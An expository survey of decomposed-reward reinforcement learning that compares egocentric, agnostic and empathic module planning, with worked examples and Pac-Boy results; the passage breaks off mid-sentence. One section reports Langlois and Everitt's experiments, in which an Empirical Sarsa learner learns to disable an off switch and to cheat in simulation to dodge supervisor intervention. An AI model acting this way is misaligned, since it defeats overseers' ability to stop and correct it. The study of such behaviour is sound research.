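Juozapaitis and colleagues arrive at the same rule while trying to explain an agent's choices, and call it decomposed reward Q-learning, or drQ. Their pseudocode covers three algorithms that differ only in the line that sets the target action. In drQ, this is the action with the largest total. In drSARSA, it is the action the agent takes next, as in Q-decomposition. In the version they call HRA, it is the action with the largest value in each module.

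The name "HRA" (hybrid reward architecture), which refers to a 2017 design by van Seijen and colleagues, can be confusing. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi and Tavakoli, 2022) describes HRA as using "mean bootstrapping", which is agnostic planning. Laroche and colleagues, whose team overlaps with van Seijen's, also class it as agnostic. Juozapaitis and colleagues' criticisms of "HRA" apply to egocentric modules, so they may not apply to the agnostic version.

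Juozapaitis and colleagues trace the drQ rule to a 2004 paper by Kok and Vlassis on teams of cooperating agents. The rule also appears in a method, discussed by Fatemi and Tavakoli, that learns values on a logarithmic scale. Because zero and negative numbers have no logarithm, the method splits the reward into a positive and a negative part and learns a value for each. Both parts use the action that is best overall as their target action. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) applies the rule to a robot that picks a point in a camera image as its action. A separate neural network for each part of the reward assigns a value to every pixel, and the robot acts on the pixel with the highest sum. The paper attributes the match with training on the total reward to the networks' shared target action.

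Explanations need each module's value to be right, not just the total. Juozapaitis and colleagues explain why an agent prefers one action to another by listing the difference in each module's value. At A, the agent chooses between a reward of 3 and moving to B. With drQ, taking the reward is worse by 7.8 for the goal module and better by 9 for the guard module, so the agent takes it by a margin of 1.2. A person can read this as giving up a larger prize to avoid a penalty. With egocentric modules, the agent moves to B, and the explanation lists a gain of 7.8 for the goal module and no difference for the guard module. A person relying on this explanation would conclude that moving to B was safe.

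Values learned with drSARSA can mislead too, because they include the effects of exploration. Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that reducing exploration doesn't fully solve this. An explanation compares the chosen action with one the agent rejected, and the agent has to keep trying the rejected action to value it accurately. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025), which splits an agent's expected future by time step instead of by module, also uses off-policy learning, which allows comparisons between optimal and non-optimal actions.

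### Why the separate values converge later

Existing proofs for Q-learning show that the total value in drQ converges. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that, under the same conditions, each module's values converge to that module's share of the return under the optimal policy.

This needs a separate proof because convergence proofs usually work by treating the learning rule as an operation that turns one table of values into another and showing that this operation is a contraction. Applying a contraction to two different tables reduces the distance between them to at most γ times what it was, so repeating it brings any starting table closer and closer to a single fixed point. Q-learning has this property because changing every value by at most some amount can't change their maximum by more than that amount.

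The update for a single drQ module lacks it. Suppose the modules have these values in the next state.

| Action | Module 1 | Module 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| South | 0 | 9.9 | 9.9 |

The target action is north. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no immediate reward, module 1's target is 9 and module 2's is 0. If module 2's value for south rises by 0.2, to 10.1, the target action becomes south, module 1's target falls from 9 to 0, and module 2's rises from 0 to 9.09. The change of 0.2 in one value moves each module's target by about 9, but the sum of the targets rises only from 9 to 9.09.

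Juozapaitis and colleagues show that although the modules' updates don't appear to form a contraction early on, they do after a finite number of steps. The example suggests that this is because the jumps happen only when the target action changes, and the order of the actions settles as the totals approach the optimal values. Suppose the best action in every state is worth at least 1 more than the next best. Once every total is less than 0.5 from its true value, the best action always ranks first, so the target action in each state is fixed. Each module is then evaluating a fixed policy, and its update is a contraction whose fixed point is the module's correct value.

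This reasoning depends on each state having a single best action. When two goals are equally good, small errors in the totals could keep changing the target action, and the modules' separate values could keep shifting even though their total converges.

In practice, the modules' separate values may remain unreliable for some time after the agent starts to behave well. The theorem also applies only when the values are stored in a table. Juozapaitis and colleagues extend drQ to neural networks by making the same change to the standard deep Q-network, but they don't prove that this version converges.

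### The target action matters more than the type of learning

Modular agents don't need on-policy learning to reach the optimum. Russell and Zimdars showed that Sarsa modules reach it and Q-learning modules don't, but drQ also reaches it and is off-policy, so it can learn from random actions, old logs or another agent's experience. Q-learning modules fall short because they use the wrong target action.

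*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) supports this with work on a different problem. It studies a single learner whose actions something else can override, such as a human supervisor who might step in before a robot damages itself. A module in a modular agent is in much the same position, since it may favour one action while the arbitrator takes another.

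Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the values that would be optimal if nobody ever intervened, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The agent learns from the executed actions and their results, but its update target always uses the best next action by its own values, so its estimates don't account for future interventions. An egocentric module's estimates likewise assume that it will choose every future action, even though the arbitrator may choose differently.

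For Sarsa, the result depends on what "the next action" means, since the learner's policy may select one action and the supervisor may execute another. Langlois and Everitt analyse both versions. "Virtual Sarsa" draws the target action from the learner's own policy and converges to the same values as Q-learning if that policy gradually becomes greedy. "Empirical Sarsa" uses the executed action, so its values include the effect of future overrides. Both are on-policy in the sense that they use an action from a current policy instead of taking a maximum. In earlier experiments, Leike and colleagues found that Sarsa adapts to interventions and Q-learning doesn't, and suggested that the on-policy/off-policy distinction was the reason. Langlois and Everitt conclude that this distinction doesn't predict how a learner responds to interventions.

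Adding drQ to their three learners completes the pattern.

| Learner | Type | Target action | Allows for future overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Off-policy | The learner's own best | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | On-policy | Drawn from the learner's own policy | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | On-policy | The one executed | Yes |
| drQ | Off-policy | The arbitrator's best | Yes |

Whether a learner should account for overrides depends on their purpose. In one of Langlois and Everitt's tests, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless it first disables an off switch. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa leave the switch alone, but Empirical Sarsa learns to disable it. In another test, the agent passes a bottle of whisky that gives a small reward but makes many of its later actions random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drink it, while Empirical Sarsa learns to avoid it. The arbitrator's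 overrides are more like the whisky's effects, because they are part of how the agent will actually behave, and the agent loses reward if its values leave them out.

Empirical Sarsa may have no stable solution in this setting, a weakness that doesn't carry over to a modular agent with full state and a summing arbitrator. Langlois and Everitt describe a learner that can take 2 and stop, lose 2 and stop, or wait for a reward of 1 and choose again, with a discount factor of 0.9. If its policy is to wait every time, a supervisor makes it lose 2 instead. As long as the policy sometimes takes the 2, waiting is worth at least 2.8, so the learner should always wait. But once it always waits, waiting is worth only 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 and the learner should take the 2, so no policy is consistent with its own values. In the modular agent, the override follows from the modules' own totals, and the optimal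 values of the whole task are always a consistent solution.

Empirical Sarsa also accounts for overrides from the next step on, but not for overrides of the current action. In a third test, the learner can do a task in simulation or for real, and can cheat in either. Honest work earns a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 for real, and cheating adds 1. If the learner's policy would cheat in simulation, a supervisor aborts its attempt to cheat for real, and the reward is −3. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose the real task, tried to cheat and were stopped. Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation and cheated there for a reward of 1, although honest work on the real task would have earned 2. It had compared actions in the real task as if the supervisor would allow each one. This doesn't matter for a module, which only has to predict what will follow if the agent takes a given action. The arbitrator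 then chooses an action and takes it.

### Critics that share one policy

Many recent agents have no separate rule for choosing a target action. An actor-critic agent has an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates that policy's Q-values. Training alternates between improving the critic's estimates and adjusting the actor towards actions with high estimated Q-values. This design suits tasks with continuous actions, such as setting the forces in a robot's joints, where finding the action with the highest value would require a search at every step.

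MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe how to divide such a critic. The critic has one output for each part of the reward, and each output learns from its own part with the algorithm's usual update. The actor then improves its policy using the weighted sum of the outputs.

In their main example, the critic's target action comes from the current actor, and all the outputs use that same action, so they all estimate returns under the current joint policy. The recorded steps may come from much older versions of the policy, so this is off-policy learning. No output chooses its own next action, so the egocentric bias doesn't arise. The guarantee is weaker than the one for empathic planning with tables, since the critic and the actor are neural networks and the policy may never reach the optimum.

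Soft actor-critic, the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues adapt, trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates to offset the overestimation that noise causes. A designer can still introduce a related error by taking this minimum separately for each output instead of for the total. Suppose the first critic gives a goal output of 5 and a guard output of −3, and the second gives 4 and −1. The totals are 2 and 3, so the algorithm should use 2. Taking the lower value for each output gives 4 and −3, which sum to 1, lower than either critic's total.

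Taking separate minima has the opposite effect to the egocentric inversion, because a sum of separate minima is never higher than the minimum of the sums. MacGlashan and colleagues found that it reduced performance. Their solution, which resembles the empathic one, is to have every output use the estimate from whichever of the two critics has the lower total.

### The three methods side by side

The table below assumes that the modules have finished learning, share a discount factor and store their values in tables.

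| | Egocentric | Agnostic | Empathic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy that the modules evaluate | Each module's own best policy | The random policy | The arbitrator's best policy |
| Error in the total | Never too low, and too high where the modules' plans conflict | Never too high, and far too low near danger | None |
| Attractors | Possible, especially with a high discount factor | None, though the agent may stay put to avoid danger | None |
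| Guarantee with full state | Each module's values converge, but the agent can perform arbitrarily badly | The agent does at least as well as a random policy | The agent's policy is optimal |

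## Partial views and reusable modules

On-policy Q-decomposition and empathic planning both reach the optimum if every module receives the full state, but this removes the main reason for having modules. In Pac-Boy, a fruit module would go from 152 states to about 10²⁸. Egocentric and agnostic modules need only a small part of the state, and a programmer can move them from one agent to another without retraining. Many designers accept a biased total to keep these advantages.

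### One local state, two joint actions

A module's local state is the part of the full state that the module receives. The arbitrator can choose different actions in two situations that have the same local state for a module.

Suppose the agent steps out of a side passage into a corridor. One fruit lies two steps to the left, and another lies one step to the right unless the agent has already eaten it. Each fruit is worth 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. The left fruit's module tracks only the agent's position and whether that fruit is there.

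If the right fruit is gone, the agent should go left. If the right fruit is still there, the agent should eat it first, because that earns 1 + 0.9³ = 1.729, while starting with the left fruit earns 0.9 + 0.9⁴ = 1.556. The left module's correct target for the step into the corridor therefore depends on a fruit it doesn't track.

| Right fruit | Next joint action | Steps until the agent eats the left fruit | Left module's correct target |
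|---|---|---|---|
| Gone | Left | 2 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| Still there | Right | 4 | 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.656 |

The module's table has a single entry for both cases. If the two cases are equally common, a Sarsa module's value settles around their average, 0.733. When both fruits are present, the right module adds 0.9, so the total is 1.633 when it should be 1.556. When only the left fruit is present, the total is 0.733 when it should be 0.81.

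The average also shifts during training. As the agent gets better at eating right-hand fruits, it finds them gone more often. This changes the left module's value, which may change what the arbitrator does.

An empathic module has to replace the arbitrator's choice with a guess based on its local state. Laroche and colleagues give the equation

Qⱼ(xⱼ, a) = E[ rⱼ + γ Qⱼ(xⱼ′, gⱼ) ]

where xⱼ is module j's local state, xⱼ′ is the next one, and gⱼ is the module's guess at the arbitrator's next action. The optimality proof relied on every module using the same target action, a⁺. Here the guesses can differ, so the sum no longer becomes the maximum of the total. If both modules in the corridor guess their own favourite action, the total is 0.81 + 0.9 = 1.71, the same as with egocentric planning. If the right fruit is gone and the left module guesses "right", the total is 0.656, which is too low.

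Adding the right-hand fruit to the left module's local state would fix this example. But any additional fruit could also draw the agent away, so the module would end up tracking everything.

### Convergence without optimality

Egocentric and agnostic modules don't have to guess, because their targets don't depend on the arbitrator. They therefore keep a convergence guarantee even with partial states. Laroche and colleagues, who credit the theorem to van Seijen and colleagues, state it for modules whose local environments are Markov:

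P(next local state | local state, action) = P(next local state | all earlier local states and actions)

If this holds for every module, the arbitrator combines values by a fixed rule, and each module uses an off-policy algorithm that would converge for a single learner, all the modules converge.

The proof treats each module as a separate learner that learns from another policy's behaviour. Off-policy learning already allows this, provided that policy keeps trying every action in every local state. The condition on the local state concerns only how that state responds to an action, not how the arbitrator chooses the action. In the corridor, a step left always moves the agent one square left, whether or not the right fruit is there, so the left module meets the condition even though it can't predict the arbitrator's choices.

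Some modules look self-contained but depend on things outside their local state. When the wolf catches the bunny, the bunny reappears somewhere else, so FindFood's next local state depends on the wolf, which FindFood doesn't track. FindFood's history contains clues about the wolf. For example, a bunny that has just turned away from nearby food is probably close to the wolf, and so more likely to be caught on the next step.

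The theorem guarantees convergence to the values of a policy that the agent may never follow. The egocentric left module converges to 0.81 for the step into the corridor, even if the arbitrator always turns right. The modules in the two-goal deadlock had also converged, but the agent received no reward.

van Seijen, Fatemi and Romoff (2016), in *Improving Scalability of Reinforcement Learning by Separation of Concerns*, describe the difficulty in terms of which learners depend on which. In their framework, several learners solve one task together and can send each other signals. If learner 1's values depend on learner 2's future behaviour and learner 2's on learner 1's, each is learning in an environment that the other keeps changing, and Q-learning may not converge. If the dependencies contain no such loop, it does, because the independent learners settle first and the others follow.

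To break a loop, the paper gives a learner a "trainer", a fixed policy that stands in for the other learners while that learner is learning. The trainer can be as simple as random behaviour, which resembles agnostic planning. A designer could also choose a fixed policy closer to what the arbitrator will probably do. That would keep the convergence guarantee, and the modules' values would be more accurate if the designer guessed well. The paper warns that convergence doesn't mean the resulting policy is good.

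### Why an easier target can be worth a worse optimum

Some designers deliberately choose a biased target. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) argues that the optimal values of a large task may be too complicated for a neural network to learn well. It proposes training on different values that are easier to learn and still lead to good, though generally not optimal, behaviour. Splitting the reward achieves this if each part depends on only a few features of the state.

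Their paper defines both an egocentric and an agnostic target for this architecture, which may explain why later papers disagree about which one "HRA" means. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) describes the egocentric version and contrasts it with RD², a similar design by Lin and colleagues whose target uses the action with the highest total across all outputs. A designer can use that target when the outputs share the full state.

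van Seijen and colleagues tested the value of partial states on a 10 by 10 grid with ten possible fruit locations, five of which held a fruit in each episode. The full network had 110 inputs, one for each position and each possible fruit. When they restricted each module to the agent's position and its own fruit, the modular agent improved considerably. When they used the same restricted network for an ordinary deep Q-network, which learns from the total reward, its performance got worse.

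A likely reason is that the true value of one fruit depends on where the others are, since their positions determine the order in which the agent collects the fruits. A network made of one-fruit parts can't represent that dependence, but it can represent egocentric or agnostic values exactly, because those ignore the other fruits.

### The dispute over local Sarsa

Sprague and Ballard train modules with Sarsa on partial states, despite the averaging problem in the corridor. Laroche and colleagues object that a module can't accurately estimate the agent's policy from a partial state, and that Sprague and Ballard ignore this difficulty even though it threatens convergence. They also say that Russell and Zimdars's work doesn't allow modules to learn on local states.

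That last criticism may be too strong. Russell and Zimdars write in their abstract that some decompositions allow modules to use much smaller state and action spaces. A module loses nothing by using a smaller state if that state still determines everything about the arbitrator's future choices that affects the module's reward. The corridor doesn't meet this condition, but other tasks may.

The corridor gives some support to Sprague and Ballard's concern that policies learned in isolation may combine badly. If the two cases are equally common, the Sarsa value of 0.733 is 0.077 too high in one and 0.077 too low in the other, so it is right on average. The egocentric value of 0.81 is exact in one case and 0.154 too high in the other, so it is 0.077 too high on average.

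Rothkopf and Ballard (2010), in *Credit assignment in multiple goal embodied visuomotor behavior*, defend Sarsa on similar grounds, saying that it suits modules whose recommendations the agent may not follow. They assume that modules active at the same time either don't interfere with each other or do so in ways the agent can handle approximately. They acknowledge that a local state may omit relevant information, but suggest that an agent with a body gets enough sensory feedback to keep the uncertainty manageable.

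This defence doesn't prove that local Sarsa converges. Laroche and colleagues' empathic modules also lack a convergence proof when their states are partial, though Laroche and colleagues report that they converged in every experiment. So the disagreement is mostly about guarantees, and local Sarsa may still work well in practice.

### Changing one weight

Joint-policy values are harder to reuse than egocentric ones, even if every module receives the full state. They are specific to one combination of modules, so they can become inaccurate when a designer adds, removes or reweights a module.

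In the earlier example, the agent at A chooses between a reward of 3 and moving to B, where it can grab (12 for the goal module, −10 for the guard module) or retreat for a reward of 0. If the guard module has a weight of 2, grabbing totals 12 − 20 = −8, so the arbitrator selects retreat at B. Both modules then learn a joint-policy value of 0 for moving to B, and the agent correctly takes the 3.

Now the designer lowers the weight to 0.5. Grabbing totals 12 − 5 = 7, so moving to B is worth 0.9 × 7 = 6.3. But the stored values still describe an agent that retreats. Their total is 0 at any weight, so the agent takes the 3 instead of the 6.3.

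| Values for moving to B | Goal module | Guard module | Total at weight 2 | Total at weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint policy, learned at weight 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint policy, learned at weight 0.5 | 10.8 | −9 | −7.2 | 6.3 |
| Egocentric | 10.8 | 0 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| True value | | | 0 | 6.3 |

The values learned at a weight of 0.5 are also wrong at a weight of 2. Their total of −7.2 is the value for an agent that still grabs, but at this weight the agent would retreat.

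The agent can correct its stored values by exploring. With a learning rate of 0.5, a single random visit to B, followed by a grab, raises the total for moving there from 0 to 3.15, slightly more than the 3. In a larger task, the correction may have to propagate back through many earlier states, and the agent earns less reward in the meantime.

The egocentric values are the same at both weights, so the designer doesn't have to retrain anything when the weight changes. But their total is too high in both cases, and it leads to the right choice at a weight of 0.5 and the wrong one at a weight of 2. Like egocentric values, agnostic values don't depend on the other modules.

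van Seijen and colleagues' 2017 design uses this independence within a single task. In one version, each module learns to reach a location whether or not there is fruit there. The module reports its values to the arbitrator when a fruit is present and reports zeros otherwise. With ten locations and five fruits, there are 252 possible combinations of active modules, and the same stored values serve for all of them.

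Rothkopf and Ballard also switch modules on and off, but train them with Sarsa. In one of their tests, an agent has modules for 15 kinds of food and 5 kinds of predator. Each episode uses three foods and one predator, so there are 2,275 possible combinations. A Sarsa module's values average over the combinations it has trained in, so they may fit a particular combination poorly.

Changing the combination of modules does help the agent with a different problem, dividing the reward among them. Rothkopf and Ballard's modules receive only the total reward, and each has to estimate its own share. If modules 1 and 2 together earn 5, modules 1 and 3 earn 4, and modules 2 and 3 earn 3, their shares must be 3, 2 and 1. One combination alone would not be enough to determine these shares. Rothkopf and Ballard consider accurate values essential for reuse, and warn that incorrect ones will cause chaotic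 behaviour when only some of the modules are active.

### Arbi-Q learns which module to put in control

Simpkins and Isbell avoid the problem by never adding the modules' values. In their algorithm, Arbi-Q, the arbitrator is a reinforcement learner with its own reward, and its "actions" are the modules. One step goes like this:

1. The arbitrator selects a module, m, using its own learned values for the current state.
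2. Module m selects an action, usually the one it values most, and the agent takes it.
3. The arbitrator updates its value for having selected m, using its own reward.
4. Every module updates its value for the action, using its own reward.

The arbitrator can learn with the ordinary Sarsa update, with modules in place of actions. Its values predict the reward the agent will receive if the arbitrator puts a module in control now and then keeps choosing modules under its own policy. Each module's values only rank actions within that module, so multiplying all its rewards by 10 doesn't change which action ranks highest.

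Simpkins and Isbell compared Arbi-Q with GM-Sarsa in the bunny world, using a discount factor of 0.9 and an exploration rate that started at 0.4 and fell steadily. They paused learning at regular intervals and measured the average score per step without exploration. With comparable rewards across modules, the two algorithms reached similar scores. When Simpkins and Isbell multiplied AvoidWolf's rewards by 10, GM-Sarsa settled at a lower score, while Arbi-Q's performance didn't drop.

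The comparison favours Arbi-Q in one respect, because its arbitrator's reward was the same score that Simpkins and Isbell used to judge both algorithms. GM-Sarsa had only the modules' rewards, which no longer matched that score after the change. The test still shows that a programmer can reuse a module with a different reward scale, as long as someone writes a suitable reward for the arbitrator.

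The method's main drawback is that someone has to write that reward. Simpkins and Isbell suggest asking why the modules' goals matter (the bunny eats and avoids the wolf to live longer) or imagining the score in a video game. But whoever writes the reward must still decide how much a meal is worth compared with a wolf attack. With a summing arbitrator, the modules' reward scales determine that same tradeoff.

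The arbitrator may also need the full state. In the bunny world, its table would then hold 15,625 × 2 = 31,250 values, half as many as a single learner's 62,500, because it chooses between two modules rather than four actions. In Pac-Boy, it would choose among 75 fruit modules rather than four actions, so its table would be about 19 times as large as a single learner's. Simpkins and Isbell recommend giving the arbitrator a reduced state where possible, but it could then have the same ambiguity as the left module in the corridor.

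Arbi-Q performed equally well in the bunny world with Q-learning or Sarsa modules, but that may not be true everywhere. Suppose the agent is at A, the guard module has a weight of 1, and the arbitrator's reward is the sum of the modules' rewards. The goal module recommends moving to B. A Q-learning guard module values both actions at 0, so if the arbitrator selects it, the agent takes the 3 only if the module happens to break the tie in favor of that action. A Sarsa guard module learns that the arbitrator will let the goal module grab at B, so it values moving there at −9 and recommends taking the 3. The arbitrator can then get the best outcome by selecting the guard module.

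Q-learning modules, on the other hand, make convergence easier to establish. If their local environments are Markov, their values don't depend on the arbitrator, so there is no feedback loop between the two. The modules can converge first, and the arbitrator can then learn in a stable environment. Simpkins and Isbell also allow a programmer to train the modules beforehand and freeze them. Either way, the arbitrator has to learn again when the set of modules changes.

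### Scoring stored policies on every reward

Another approach keeps the summed values but ensures that each sum describes a single policy. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) developed it in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* for agents that face a series of tasks with different rewards in the same environment.

Applied to modules, the agent stores each module's best policy and evaluates that policy on every module's reward. Let Qⱼⁱ(s, a) be module j's expected return if the agent takes action a and then follows stored policy i. With weights wⱼ, the agent scores each action as

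score(s, a) = max over policies i of Σ wⱼ Qⱼⁱ(s, a)

and takes the action with the highest score. An egocentric total puts the maximum and the sum in the other order.

In the two-goal example, stored policy 1 takes goal 1 and stored policy 2 takes goal 2. The scores below use a discount factor of 0.9.

| Action | Total under policy 1 | Total under policy 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take goal 1 | 1 + 0 | 1 + 0 | 1 |
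| Take goal 2 | 0 + 1 | 0 + 1 | 1 |
| Stay | 0.9 + 0 | 0 + 0.9 | 0.9 |

Staying no longer gets credit for both goals, so the agent takes one of them.

Barreto and colleagues call this way of choosing actions generalized policy improvement. They prove that the resulting agent does at least as well as any of the stored policies. If the agent takes the highest-scoring action and then follows the policy behind that score, its expected return equals the score. If it chooses again in the next state, it can switch to a policy with a higher score there, so its expected return can only stay the same or rise. Each score is therefore a lower bound on the agent's expected return and on the optimal value.

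If the stored totals are wrong by up to ε, the guarantee weakens by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.9, errors of 0.01 could weaken it by up to 0.2. Hunt and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't depend on how the agent obtains the values.

Barreto and colleagues obtain them with successor features. A feature is a quantity the environment produces at each step, such as a module's reward. Its successor feature is the discounted total the agent expects to collect under a given policy. If the total reward is a weighted sum of features, the policy's value is the same weighted sum of its successor features. When the weights change, the agent can recompute this value just by taking the new weighted sum.

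For example, at A, the successor features for moving to B are 10.8 and −9 under the goal module's policy, and 0 and 0 under the guard module's policy. With a guard weight of 2, the totals are −7.2 and 0, so the score is 0. With a weight of 0.5, they are 6.3 and 0, so the score is 6.3. Both scores equal the true values, and the agent makes the right choice in both cases without further learning.

The lower bound can also be too low, because it's possible that none of the stored policies compromises between modules. Suppose that at a junction the agent can go north for rewards of 10 and 0 to two modules, south for 0 and 10, or east for 8 and 8. One step earlier, it can end the task with a reward of 6 for each module. Both modules' policies move to the junction, where module 1's goes north and module 2's goes south. Under either policy, the move has a discounted total of 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the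 agent ends the task for a total of 12. Moving to the junction and going east would have given 0.9 × 16 = 14.4. An egocentric agent would choose correctly here, because it values the move at 9 + 9 = 18 and would go east once it reached the junction.

Storing a policy for a similar combination of rewards would help. Barreto and colleagues prove that the agent's loss is at most

2/(1 − γ) × (φ × d + ε)

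where φ is the largest possible size of the feature vector and d is the distance between the new weights and the closest weights for which the agent has stored an optimal policy. This is useful only if d is small. In the two-goal example, the stored policies have weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the combined task has weights of (1, 1), so d is 1. Even with perfect values, the bound allows a loss of 20 in a task where the agent can earn at most 1.

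Barreto and colleagues tested the method in a four-room world where the agent collected some objects and avoided others on its way to a goal. The rewards for three classes of object changed every 20,000 steps, over 250 tasks. The method's average return was more than double that of an earlier method that also reused old policies. In another test, they trained a simulated robot arm to reach 4 of 12 targets, and it also got better at reaching the other 8. Neither experiment compared the method with egocentric modules. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extends the guarantees to tasks whose rewards aren't weighted sums of the features.

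The stored values stay valid when the designer adds a module, because the old policies don't change. But the agent has to evaluate every old policy on the new module's reward, and the new policy on all the old rewards, so n modules need n² sets of values.

Each set also needs a larger state. To evaluate FindFood's policy on AvoidWolf's reward, the agent has to track the bunny's position, the food, and the wolf, which together make up the full state. The food determines where the bunny goes, and the wolf determines the penalty.

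With more modules, the reduction in states can still be large. For the fruits in Pac-Boy, each combination of one fruit's policy and another fruit's reward needs only the player's position and the presence of the two fruits, or 304 states. The 75 fruits would need about 1.7 million states in all, compared with 11,400 for egocentric modules and about 10²⁸ for a single learner. This approach also requires no assumption about the agent's next action, because the stored policy's local state determines it.

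## What the experiments found

In 2017, Laroche and colleagues made the fullest comparison of egocentric, agnostic and empathic planning by training all three kinds of module on Pac-Boy. Each module received only part of the state, so none of the resulting agents was guaranteed to be optimal.

### Six agents in one maze

The Pac-Boy maze is an 11 by 11 grid with 76 open positions. The player always starts in the same place, and each of the other 75 positions has a 50% chance of holding a fruit when a game begins. Two ghosts move at random. The player receives a reward of +1 for eating a fruit and -10 for touching a ghost. The game ends when the player has eaten all the fruit, or after 300 steps.

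The modular agents had one module for each fruit position and one for each ghost. The arbitrator counted a fruit's module only while the fruit was there, so that module's table needed 76 states, one for each position of the player. A ghost's module tracked the positions of the player and the ghost, which gives 76 × 76 = 5,776 states. The ghosts behave alike, so their modules shared a table. In total, each agent stored values for 11,476 local states.

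Laroche and colleagues tested egocentric modules with discount factors of 0.4 and 0.9, and agnostic and empathic modules with 0.9 only. They also tested two baselines that learned from the total reward. One was a standard deep Q-network that received an image of the maze. The other was linear Q-learning with one weight for each local state of each module, 17,252 in total.

Each agent trained for a million steps, in 50 epochs of 20,000, and played 80 test games after each epoch. The best possible average score is 37.5, the average number of fruits. A player that moves at random scores about −80, so it must hit a ghost at least eight times in an average game.

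| Agent | Discount factor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Egocentric | 0.4 | Near-optimal, and slightly faster to train than the empathic agent |
| Empathic | 0.9 | Near-optimal, with some trouble eating the last fruits |
| Agnostic | 0.9 | Fairly good, but rarely ate all the fruit |
| Deep Q-network | – | Far from optimal, and sometimes hit by ghosts |
| Egocentric | 0.9 | Barely better than linear Q-learning |
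| Linear Q-learning | – | Poor |

The egocentric agent with a discount factor of 0.9 walked to the middle of the maze and waited there for the ghosts, which is the deadlock that the theory predicts. The fruit and ghost modules meet the condition for convergence, so the agent was acting on nearly final values and longer training would not have helped.

With a discount factor of 0.4, the same kind of agent played almost perfectly. An egocentric agent with Pac-Boy's four actions can't get stuck when the discount factor is below 1/2. At 0.4, a fruit that the agent would reach on its fifth step is worth 0.4⁴, about 0.026, compared with 1 for a fruit next to it, so the agent nearly always heads for the closest one. Laroche and colleagues compare the game to the travelling salesman problem, in which the aim is to find the shortest route through a set of places. They consider going to the nearest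 fruit near-optimal in this game.

The scoring also favours this agent. A game allows 300 steps for an average of 37.5 fruits, or eight steps per fruit, and an inefficient route doesn't lower the score unless time runs out. Even so, the short-sighted agent tended to finish about 20 steps sooner than the empathic one.

The agent was also good at avoiding ghosts, since the ghost modules nearly always outweigh the fruit modules when a ghost is near. It could therefore pass close to a ghost to eat a fruit without real risk.

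The agnostic agent was too cautious to do this, because its ghost modules computed their values as if the player moved at random. While plenty of fruit remained, the fruit modules' combined values could outweigh those of the ghost modules. Near the end of a game, only one or two fruit modules were left. Agnostic planning gives a distant fruit very little value, so the agent avoided ghosts that were still far away.

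(In the published text, Laroche and colleagues attribute this fear of distant ghosts to empathic planning, but they probably meant agnostic planning. They say that it led van Seijen and colleagues, whose modules were agnostic, to rescale their modules' values. They then add that the empathic agent "also" struggled with the last fruits.)

The empathic agent's trouble probably comes from its modules' partial states. Suppose a fruit is four steps away. If it is the last one, walking straight to it is worth 0.9³ = 0.729, while stepping away first is worth 0.9⁵ = 0.590, a difference of about 0.14. If a lot of other fruit is nearby, the agent will get to this one much later whichever way it steps now, so the difference is close to zero. The state of the fruit's module is the same in both situations. If they are equally common, the module learns a difference of about 0.07, half of what it should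 be for the last fruit, and a small influence from the ghost modules can then turn the agent around.

Despite this, the empathic agent robustly learned a near-optimal policy within 10 epochs, or 200,000 steps.

The modular agents did better than the linear baseline because of how they learned. Both could represent the same totals, since the baseline added up one weight for each module's local state. But the baseline adjusted all of those weights using a single error in the total, while each module learned from its own reward.

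The comparison with the deep Q-network is less informative, because Laroche and colleagues used a version that clips rewards. Clipping normally limits every reward to between −1 and 1. The penalty for hitting a ghost would then be no larger than the reward for eating a fruit, which may be why the network sometimes hit ghosts.

### Noise and the short-sighted agent

The basic game gave little reason to prefer empathic planning to egocentric planning with a low discount factor. Laroche and colleagues therefore ran a second test in 2017, adding random noise to every module's reward at every step. The noise had a mean of zero, so it didn't change the correct values, and a standard deviation of 0.01 or 0.1.

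The empathic agent did better than the egocentric one, even when its noise had 100 times the variance (a standard deviation of 0.1, compared with 0.01 for the egocentric agent).

A rough calculation shows why. If a fruit is ten steps away and the discount factor is 0.4, stepping towards it is worth 0.4⁹ and stepping away is worth 0.4¹¹, a difference of about 0.0002. With a discount factor of 0.9, the difference is about 0.074.

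The modules learned at a constant rate of 0.1, which never averages the noise away completely. Each stored value keeps a typical error of about 0.23 times the standard deviation of the noise, or 0.0023 for the weaker noise and 0.023 for the stronger, before counting errors that spread from later states. With a discount factor of 0.4, the error from the weaker noise is ten times as large as the difference that should guide the agent. With a discount factor of 0.9, even the error from the stronger noise is only about a third as large as the corresponding difference.

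By the same estimate, the short-sighted agent can locate a single fruit only within about seven steps under the weaker noise and about four under the stronger. Once it has eaten everything nearby, it has no reliable signal to follow. Raising the discount factor would let it sense fruit from further away but also bring back the deadlock.

Laroche and colleagues expect similar problems when modules use approximations or when actions have random results. They didn't test either case, but both would add errors to the stored values, and with a low discount factor even small errors can change the agent's choice of action. They take the noise test as support for empathic planning in general, but a test in one maze is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion.

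### Egocentric values are easier to learn

The best evidence in favour of egocentric values comes from a third experiment in the same 2017 paper, in which the agent collects five randomly placed fruits on a 5 by 5 grid. Laroche and colleagues removed trial and error from the task. They calculated the correct values for 1,000 random states, trained a neural network to reproduce them, and had the agent always move to the neighbouring square with the highest predicted value.

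The networks were identical except for the values they learned to predict:

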